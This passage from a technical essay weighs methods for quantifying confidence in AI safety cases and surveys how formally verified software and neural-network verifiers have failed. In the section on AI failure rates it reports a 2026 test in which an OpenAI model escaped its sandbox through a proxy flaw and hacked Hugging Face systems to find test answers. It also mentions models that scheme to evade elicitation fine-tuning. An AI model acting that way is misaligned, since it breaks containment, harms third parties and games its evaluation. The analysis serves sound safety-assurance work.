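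Suppose a reviewer now raises the possibility, and the team gives it a 3% chance. Thirty of the 900 systems that looked safe then count as unsafe, so the risk after proof B, with the doubtful abstraction, rises from 36/936 to 66/936, or 7.1%. The system hasn't changed, but it no longer meets the board's 5% limit. The Baconian grade falls from 3\|6 to 3\|7, and would have fallen by the same amount if the chance had been one in a million.

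In Assurance 2.0, the library affects the step from the five subclaims to the top-level claim. That step needs a side-claim that the list of faults is complete, and *Assurance 2.0* requires evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers must consider hazards both individually and in combination. The sandbox reviewers avoided considering combinations by assuming at most one fault. Once someone points out the library, the top-level claim is unsupported, even if the company has proved all five subclaims.

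This logical check also corrects a flaw in the probability calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that deleting a whole branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence in its conclusion. Unless the branch was redundant, the shortened argument fails the logical check because the remaining subclaims no longer guarantee the conclusion, and the developers have to repair it.

A Bayesian can prepare for unlisted faults by reserving some probability for them, in what philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. When someone describes a new fault, its probability comes out of this reserve. If the reviewers had reserved 3% from the start, discovering the library would have used up the reserve without raising the total probability of a fault.

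Nobody knows whether a proof would catch a fault that nobody has described, so it is hard to say how the proof should affect the reserve. With 3% in reserve, the risk after proof B is 4.6% if the proof would catch the unknown fault whenever the abstraction is faithful, and 7.1% if it never would. The board's limit lies between these figures, so the decision depends on how likely the proof is to catch the unknown fault, and there is no objective basis for estimating that.

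Looking for defeaters doesn't remove this difficulty. Diemert and colleagues point out that listing doubts only shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?" Developers can answer that experienced people used a systematic method, but some doubt will remain. To accept that doubt as residual, they have to assess its risk, and Barrett and colleagues note that this is hard to do convincingly for a hazard nobody has foreseen.

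Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience in such cases. The company could give the agent invented customer records instead of real ones, so that a leak would do little harm, even through a route no one had anticipated.

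## What happened when the confidence methods were tried

The sandbox example shows how the methods behave once everyone accepts the numbers, but not whether the results can be trusted. Some researchers have tried to make published formulas fail, others have asked the people who write safety cases which methods they use, and one group has applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an AI safety case.

### Twelve techniques and a botched proof

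In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five of the proposals use Bayesian networks. Six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, which lets an assessor assign some belief to "don't know" as well as to "true" and "false". One takes a weighted average of ratings on a five-point scale.

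For each proposal, they noted its claims and supporting evidence. They then tried to reproduce its worked example and altered it to look for an absurd result. Where they could, they kept the original weights and settings so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They reproduced ten examples, some only approximately. One required guessing at unpublished parameters, and another required the authors' own software. They found counterexamples for nine of the ten. The papers on the other two techniques, one by Guiochet and colleagues, had no worked example they could replicate.

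One counterexample involves a proof. In a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, an assessor gives each piece of evidence three scores that add up to one, for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway imagine a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification shows that the engineers have eliminated the first 20, and each proof scores 0.8 for sufficiency. Testing and an analysis of how failures combine score 0.815 together for the last hazard. The technique averages the scores:

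(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) ÷ 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it was meant to show. The assessor lowers its sufficiency to 0.05, and the average becomes:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 21 = 0.765

Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the case would pass without any evidence that hazard 20 is under control. It would also pass, with a score of 0.777, if all the proofs were good but operating records showed hazard 21 occurring far more often than the safety limit allows.

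Six of the twelve techniques let strong evidence hide weak or missing evidence. With three, the result depended on how finely the analyst divided the hazards. In one Bayesian network, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Such a weak response to doubts about the hazard list would matter a great deal for a partial proof, because the proof leaves open whether anyone has overlooked a hazard.

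Only two of the proposals came with empirical support. In one study, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a verbal scale. When they rated the same argument again, their two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps. Their ratings differed from the proposed formula's results by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, so the formula matched their ratings about as closely as their own repeat ratings did. But the researchers had used the same ratings to set the formula's parameters, and the students may have judged the arguments badly. In the other study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a technique. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

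Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. They did not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. Their counterexamples show that a formula can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They accepted that a technique with some absurd results might still be accurate enough to be useful, but said its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show this.

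### A reply from outside the twelve

Assurance 2.0 was not among the techniques, but Bloomfield and Rushby defend it against the criticisms. They mainly argue that reviewers would reject the claim about hazard 20 before anyone calculated an average.

This works if somebody notices the wrong premises. If nobody does, the assessor will give the botched proof 0.8 like the others, and neither the logical check nor the calculation will reveal the problem. Reviewers may also notice that a claim is weaker than the rest and accept it anyway. If 20 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 60%, the average is 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They suggest multiplying the confidences as an additional warning, which here gives about 22%.

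Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how finely analysts divide the hazards. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten narrower subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. They say that if a developer split one test campaign into ten, each part would justify less confidence than the whole, so the average would not change wildly.

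That is true of tests but not of proofs. A proof about one module can be as certain as a proof about ten, so a developer could split one large theorem into ten small ones and raise the average without proving anything new. Reviewers can prevent this when they use Bloomfield and Rushby's formula by weighting each subclaim by its share of the risk. If the large theorem's half share is divided among the ten small ones, the result stays at 72.5%.

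Their reply about the hazard list is stronger. They multiply the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument by the confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the list is 99.9%, the result is 89.9%, and if it is 85%, the result is 76.5%. If confidence in the list were 0.1%, the argument would fail the logical check.

### What practitioners use

In Diemert, Shortt and Weber's 2024 interviews with 19 practitioners, the most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number, and some doubted that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks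 and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

The interviewees were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could easily reach them, so they may not represent the profession. Even in a random sample, 13 negative views out of 19 would be compatible with anywhere from about 46% to 85% of all practitioners holding a negative view. At most two people named each of Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence, so most of the critics had probably never relied on the methods they distrusted.

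Peer review may be common simply because it is familiar and easy to arrange. The interviews didn't test whether two reviewers would agree on a case, or whether the cases reviewers approved were sound. An organisation that relies on peer review to assess a proof needs a reviewer who can read the specification and knows the real system well enough to compare it with the model.

### Seven components of a cyber misuse case

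Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a cyber misuse case, the seven-day limit for detecting a new kind of attack and taking the AI system offline. Each of its three stages has a piece of evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is applicable. For the shutdown stage, for example, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test represented real conditions. The seventh component is the side-claim that no time is lost between stages. Barrett and colleagues assumed the following values for illustration:

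| Stage | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They gave the seventh component 0.8. The product method multiplies all seven values, which is correct if the components are independent:

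0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each component and subtracts the total from one:

1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5

A probability can't be negative, so the result counts as zero. This method gives the lowest confidence compatible with the seven values, however the components are related. A minimum of zero gives a decision-maker no information.

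Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each component would need for the claim to reach 95%, if all seven had the same confidence, p. The product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum of doubts requires 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. The methods nearly agree because multiplying confidences and adding doubts give almost the same result when the doubts are small. To reach 95%, a case with 70 components would need about 99.93% in each. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach in this fragment, which depends partly on whether executives would shut down a profitable system.

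The methods also penalise thoroughness, since a developer who states an assumption gets a worse score than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested that assessors could raise the figure by hand to reward smaller, better-justified steps, but Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective and makes cases harder to compare.

### If one component were a proof

Suppose the developer proves that its shutdown software stops every server within a day of receiving the command. If this raises the confidence provided by the shutdown-stage evidence from 80% to 100%, the product for the whole claim rises only from 17% to 22%. Even if all three pieces of evidence were certain, the product would be only 40%, because confidence in the four side-claims would not have changed.

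A proof helps just as little with the 95% target. If one component were certain, the other six would each need 99.15% instead of 99.27%. Once a component is close to certain, further work on it barely changes the product, so the developer should work on the others.

Replacing a test with a proof could lower confidence. A test of the emergency procedure can include the executives who have to order the shutdown, while a proof about the software doesn't cover them. If reviewers therefore lower their confidence in the side-claim for this stage from 0.7 to 0.5, confidence in the stage falls from 0.56 to 0.50, even though the proof is flawless. The developer could keep the test and add the proof, or redesign the system so that it shuts down without an executive's order. The redesign would make the proof more valuable because the claim would no longer depend on the executives.

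### How much the choice of formula matters

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product of confidences or the sum of doubts for general use. They say these methods always give very low confidence in the top-level claim, and that the results depend little on the structure of the argument. In their 2025 report, they instead offer several formulas and ask assessors to choose one based on how the subclaims are related. The next table applies five formulas to their example of three subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. The last column shows the results if a proof raises the 90% confidence to 100%.

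| Formula | When it applies | Result | Result with the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All subclaims are needed, and may be related in any way | 55% | 65% |
| Product | All are needed, and are independent | 61% | 68% |
| Average | They cover separate, equally important parts of the claim | 85% | 88% |
| Highest value | They address the same concerns, so the strongest covers the rest | 90% | 100% |
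| Product of doubts | They support the same claim independently | 99.7% | 100% |

The choice of formula affects the confidence figure far more than the proof does. A developer who wanted a high figure could call the subclaims independent support for the same claim and report 99.7%, while a cautious reviewer could report 55% from the same estimates. Before choosing a formula, they would need to agree on how the subclaims are related, which no formula can determine.

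The two results of 100% are also too high if there is any doubt about the model behind the proof. With 90% confidence in the model, and none in the subclaim if the model is wrong, the proof justifies only 90% confidence in the subclaim, the same as before the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the cyber misuse example. The three stages can't count as independent support for the same claim, because the developer needs all of them and each depends on the stages before it, so the two multiply the chance of detection by the chance of revision given detection and the chance of shutdown given both. Barrett and colleagues had already worded some of their subclaims as conditionals, so the result equals the simple product of the three stages, 22%. The earlier 17% also includes the side-claim about delays. The formula Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend in general was therefore right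 for this argument, and the figure was low because the components were doubtful.

### Fifty copies of one model as the experts

To supply the estimates, Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had no panel of human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

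Each instance gave a probability for an event. If the answers had a standard deviation of ten percentage points or more, the instances saw a summary and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the Metaculus forecasts and better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely came closer to happening 70% of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 40% of the answers were yes, a panel that said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely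 ones.

The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber misuse case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being correct, including the possibilities that serious attacks go undisclosed and that evaluators bias their tasks under pressure. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes and evades fine-tuning meant to draw out its abilities. Since the panel gave one defeater a 73% chance of being correct, the chance that all eight are wrong can't exceed 27% on its estimates. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

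Across ten runs of the procedure, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points. The paper presents this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements can vary widely. But copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different experience. Seven very different defeaters also received nearly the same probability, which may mean that the panel couldn't distinguish them well. Nobody knows which defeaters are correct, so the good results on Metaculus questions may not carry over to them.

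Current AI models are far more capable, and a panel drawn from several developers might share fewer blind spots. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts. Such a panel could estimate how likely a partial proof's model of the system is to omit something important, if its members see both that model and a description of the real system.

Barrett and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, would use the final probability mainly to compare arguments, but they found that estimating it can improve the case. Their trial covered one small fragment with hypothetical evidence, and no developer had to base a decision on the result.

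### Comparing confidence with later failures

None of these studies compares the confidence that assessors stated with what later happened to the systems. Graydon and Holloway proposed this comparison as one of three tests for any technique. Systems that receive higher confidence should have fewer accidents. The other two tests, which check consistency, are that different people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results, and so should people who write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. A technique that always returned "medium confidence" would pass both consistency tests, so the comparison with accidents is essential.

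Such a study need not be large. Suppose researchers found 60 past claims that assessors had rated at 99% confidence, and established that all 60 were true. If only 95% of claims with that rating were true, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The researchers would have reasonable grounds to think that the assessors had not been so overconfident that only 95% of such claims were true.

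Safety cases are hard to get, and it is hard to find out whether their claims were true. Graydon and Holloway note that safety arguments are generally confidential and accidents are rare. A false claim can go unnoticed for a long time. If a developer claims a yearly accident risk of one in ten million and the real risk is one in a thousand, the system still has a 97% chance of running for 30 years without an accident. An accident-free record for one frontier model would therefore be very weak evidence that its safety case was right.

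## How formally verified software has failed in use

It is easier to check verified software against later failures than it is to check safety cases, because developers of verified software often publish the code and the proof, and anyone can look for faults in both. Researchers have done this for a compiler, three distributed systems, the security protocol behind Wi-Fi and an operating-system kernel.

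### Random programs against a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. If the translation is wrong, a correct program can misbehave, and a proof about the source code no longer applies to what the computer runs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs.

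Each program Csmith generates ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority's, that compiler probably has a bug. This works only if the program has a single correct result, but the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined, such as letting a signed integer overflow. Csmith therefore analyses the code as it generates it, discards unsafe fragments and adds runtime checks.

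Testing with Csmith treats the output that most compilers agree on as correct. It doesn't use a written specification of the right answer, so it avoids the problem of tests and a proof sharing a faulty specification. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of its translation correct. Six of CompCert's mistranslation bugs were in its front end, an unverified part that interprets the C source. One of them made the compiled program get a comparison with −1 wrong.

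Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, but the description didn't limit the number's size, so CompCert could produce one that didn't fit. The developers had assumed without proof that the assembler, which runs after CompCert, would reject such numbers, and it did.

CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the language's number conversions. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Every compiler except CompCert had bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster.

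Repeated testing and repair can also produce a compiler in which Csmith finds no faults. In an experiment with a million random programs, the rate at which LLVM, an unverified compiler, produced wrong code fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. By 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, could run a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a fault. But LLVM's developers had first fixed many bugs in the stages where Csmith found none in CompCert. The 2011 tests also included no text strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so they don't show how either compiler handled those.

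### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three were research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and have to keep those copies consistent, even when machines crash or messages arrive late. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

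| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely storing the new one, so a crash could lose data |

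None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules the servers follow to keep their copies consistent, although the researchers looked for bugs there for more than eight months.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Some violated assumptions the developers had written down. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could make a server overwrite new data with old. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee held as long as the network was reliable, which was true but of little use to someone running the servers.

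The bug in IronFleet's specification is more debatable. Suppose a client asks a counter to add one, and the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's server would correctly ignore the duplicate, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers said they already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the consistency guarantee differently. They added a comment to make the limit clear. An application that relied on the stronger guarantee could still have gone wrong.

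The tool bugs could have made a proof worthless. IronFleet's package included incompatible files that made the prover crash on startup. The build tool checked only the first message in the output, not the later crash report, and reported the program as verified. The build tool would have accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. Testing the tools with a false claim would have revealed the problem, whereas checking the proof method on paper would not have, because the prover's reasoning was not at fault.

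Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests along these lines for the edges of the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They also wrote a tool that damages a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification may be missing something. For one IronFleet function, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts to disable the protection against duplicates without making verification fail. For another function it needed about 8,000, so the method can be slow unless a developer guides it.

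### Two sound proofs and an insecure Wi-Fi protocol

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for the protocol behind WPA2, showing that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Separate proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as a counter used in encrypting each message never repeats a value with the same key.

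In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset the counter, so the device repeated values and the attacker could decrypt some of its traffic. The attacker never learned the key and could not impersonate either side in the handshake, so everything proved about the handshake was still true. The model behind the proof left out key installation, so the proof could not show that a device installs each key only once. The proofs about encryption were also still valid, but they depended on the device never repeating those values with the same key.

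In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the 2005 proof seems correct, but that apparently nobody had looked closely at how the two parts worked together. He blames part of the delay in finding the flaw on the standard, which was hard for outside researchers to obtain and gave no formal description of the handshake's states. In an Assurance 2.0 case, the step from the two proofs to "the traffic is private" would have needed a side-claim that the handshake never makes the counter repeat. Reviewers who asked for evidence of that side-claim would have found none.

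The first repairs also failed. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, recount that Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix supported only by an informal argument, and that the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included key installation, the encryption of traffic and a power-saving mode that the attacks could use. They also let the attacker in the model exploit repeated counter values.

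The newer model reproduced the known attacks when the fixes were left out. With certain later fixes included, an automated prover established that the keys stay secret. Reproducing known attacks is a good test of a model, and the 2005 model would have failed it, but passing can't show that a model includes attacks nobody has discovered. The new proof also covers only the protocol's design, so a router with faulty code could still be insecure.

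### Leaks that the seL4 proofs did not cover

An operating-system kernel controls which parts of a computer's memory each program can use, so a sandbox for an AI agent would usually depend on one. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved that its C code does what its specification requires. Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct, and wrote that "we prove everything else".

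Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, says the assembly code is about 600 lines long. It explains that assuming correct hardware means assuming the chip works as specified, operates within its intended conditions and has not been tampered with.

A later proof covered secrecy. According to *Time Protection* (2018), it rules out storage channels, in which one program passes information to another through stored data that the kernel uses, but it doesn't rule out timing channels. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one program runs, it can push another program's data out of the cache. This slows some of the second program's reads, and the second program can use the delays to work out what the first was doing, without either program reading memory it was forbidden to read.

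Spectre, an attack disclosed in January 2018, showed how serious such channels can be. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. Spectre causes the processor to guess wrong and run instructions that read secret data, then recovers the data from those traces.

The secrecy proof still holds after Spectre, but only for the information channels in its hardware model. Trustworthy Systems lists the assumption that the model captures all relevant channels and states that this is known to be false. A chip vulnerable to Spectre may even work exactly as its manual specifies, because manuals mostly describe the results of instructions and not the traces they leave in a cache. Checking the chip against its manual could therefore miss the leak.

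The developers are now trying to extend the proof. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes a kernel that divides the larger caches between programs, clears the smaller ones when it switches programs, and makes each switch take a fixed time. The kernel can clear only what the chip allows. In a separate paper, Sison (2026) says the proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The second paper also describes a gap between what developers would expect from seL4's reference manual and what its proofs establish, which matters to anyone building a verified sandbox on seL4.

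The seL4 proofs no longer need some of their 2009 assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a tool now checks the compiler's output on supported processors, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler. There could still be faults in the assembly code, start-up code and cache handling, which people have reviewed by hand.

### The 2026 library proofs and their stated limits

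Anthropic and Theorem's October 2026 proofs for 123 open-source libraries cover compiled code, so compiler bugs like those Csmith finds would not invalidate them. But the proofs apply only to single-threaded test programs and inputs below 64 megabytes.

Many servers run several threads at once. A library that never crashes in a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time, may crash if two threads change the same memory at the same time. None of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied used multiple threads, so the lack of bugs found in their protocols is little evidence about this danger either.

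Size limits can also cause failures when developers don't notice them. In Verdi, a server that had fallen about 200 requests behind could receive an update too large for its buffer and crash. The developers had relied on a limit they hadn't checked. The limit on the library proofs is explicit, but someone has to enforce it in every application that uses a library, and the proofs are too recent for us to know whether people will.

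### Which failures the proofs could have prevented

All the faults described here lay outside what the developers had proved. This is partly true by definition, because if a proof is valid, any failure must involve something it assumed or left out. The comparison with ordinary software is more informative. Heavy testing found no bugs in the proved parts, while comparable parts of ordinary software did have bugs. Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found protocol bugs in all four.

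They attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified component can break a proved property only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier, whereas a single mistake in the connecting code is enough to cause a failure.

Verified code can also fail in ways that its proof doesn't cover. One of Verdi's crashes occurred in a verified function, which ran out of memory for nested calls when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory needed to compute it. A safety case that calls a component "formally verified" therefore needs to name the properties proved, or reviewers may wrongly assume that the proof rules out crashes.

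How much danger a proof removes depends on where the faults would otherwise be. In the four unverified distributed systems, only 12 of some 550 reported bugs, or about 2%, were in the protocols. About 70% were in storage on individual machines and in management tools. If an assessor took 2% as the share of the danger that a protocol proof would catch, the proof would raise 90% confidence only to 90.2%. That is too pessimistic if a protocol bug can corrupt every copy of the data while a typical bug in a management tool is a nuisance. Even so, making the whole system safer would require work well beyond the protocol. For compilers, a proof about the middle stages covers more of the danger, since Csmith found many bugs there.

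### Why the record gives no failure rate for AI

This record contains too few cases for an assessor to estimate how often verified systems fail and apply that rate to a proof about an AI system. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in three systems. Even if the three had been a random sample and the search had been certain to find any protocol bugs, the result would be compatible with up to 63% of all such systems having one, at the 95% confidence level (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

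The systems were also not a random sample. WPA2 is well known partly because its security failed, and a verified protocol that nobody has attacked has no record of success or failure. Specialists built CompCert and seL4, so some of their quality may come from the developers' skill and from simple designs rather than the proofs. Nobody built the same systems without proofs to separate these effects.

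The number of bugs found also depends on how hard people look. Fonseca and colleagues can't say how many they missed, and they concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted faults elsewhere. To turn a bug count into a probability of failure, an assessor would need to know how often each triggering condition arises in use. Verdi's memory fault, for example, might never occur on a small network but could bring down a busy one repeatedly.

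All these systems started from written specifications. The C standard defines what a compiler must do, and the Wi-Fi standard has more than 3,000 pages. Even so, IronFleet's developers and testers disagreed about what its consistency guarantee meant. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a frontier model, so its requirement gap is probably much larger.

An AI system may also search for the cases that a proof leaves out, whereas a network repeats a message by accident. A capable agent can try one route after another until it finds a false assumption. Krentsel and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy through which its sandbox obtained software packages. The model reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's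 answers. Even a correct proof about the rest of the sandbox might not have prevented this if it had assumed that the proxy was secure.

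## Experiments with proofs about neural networks and AI agents

Compilers and kernels have written specifications, but nobody has written one for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, so researchers who verify neural networks prove narrower properties. They most often study local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer.

### What a verifier proves about one input

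An image classifier gives every possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest. For an image x and a distance ε, a verifier tries to prove that:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single colour value. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² altered pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

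To cover all possible inputs, a verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. A network calculates a + b and a − b, then adds the two results. The total is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that keeps only a range for each step gets −2 to 2 for both the sum and the difference, so it gets −4 to 4 for the total.

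The wider range is a sound over-approximation, so it can cause a false alarm. If the total must not exceed 3, the network is safe but this calculation can't prove it. The verifier can halve the ranges of a and b and check the four combinations separately. The total can't exceed 3 in any of them, so the proof succeeds. For common types of network, splitting can in principle settle any such question, but the number of pieces may double with each split, so the work grows exponentially in the worst case.

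In a safety case, a successful proof rules out someone changing this picture's label by altering the picture within the set distance. The original label may still be wrong. The proof also covers only this picture and only changes within that distance. Turning the picture by a few degrees can exceed the distance, because it can change many of the picture's values by far more than one step.

### How large the network can be

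In the 2026 edition of an annual contest, thirteen tools competed on a set of 3,618 verification problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks, which vary enormously in their number of parameters, the learned numbers inside a network. Some examples are:

| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
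| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | Labelling small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Labelling small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGG-16 | Labelling large photographs | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and a tool may fail on any of them. Some VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, which makes them much easier than the network's size suggests. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network by dividing its parameters between two graphics processors. Memory was the main obstacle, because the most precise methods store extra numbers for every neuron.

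In 2026, complete proofs are within reach for some networks with a few million parameters. The contest's transformers, the type of network used in language models, are tiny. Their designers reduced the number of layers because the full design is so hard to verify. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a coarser method, which uses a single number to bound how sensitive a network is, has reached networks with billions of parameters. But those results assume that the network calculates without rounding.

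Verifiers can be wrong. Nobody knows the right answers to most contest problems in advance. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and take away 150 for a wrong one, but they discover a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Developers built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after searching sample inputs, a verdict its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". A safety case should therefore name the tool and explain what its verdict means.

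### Proofs about exact numbers and computers that round

The organisers also changed their rules on rounding. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample's input must now obey the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software setup. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could still get a different result in another setup.

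Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) why this matters outside contests. Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision, a 64-bit format with more digits.

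The order of the steps also affects the result. Even in single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel before any rounding. A graphics processor may split a long sum into parts and combine them in an order that varies from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the exact network, and practically sound if everything it proves is also true of the deployed network. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness. In their experiments, they misled every verifier they tested.

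Doing the proof in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round and can produce outputs that the exact network never does. The exact network is therefore an abstraction of the deployed one, but not a sound over-approximation. A theoretically sound proof removes doubt about the network as specified. Closing the remaining model gap requires evidence about the machine, such as its number format and the order in which it adds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

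### Certificates that allow for rounding

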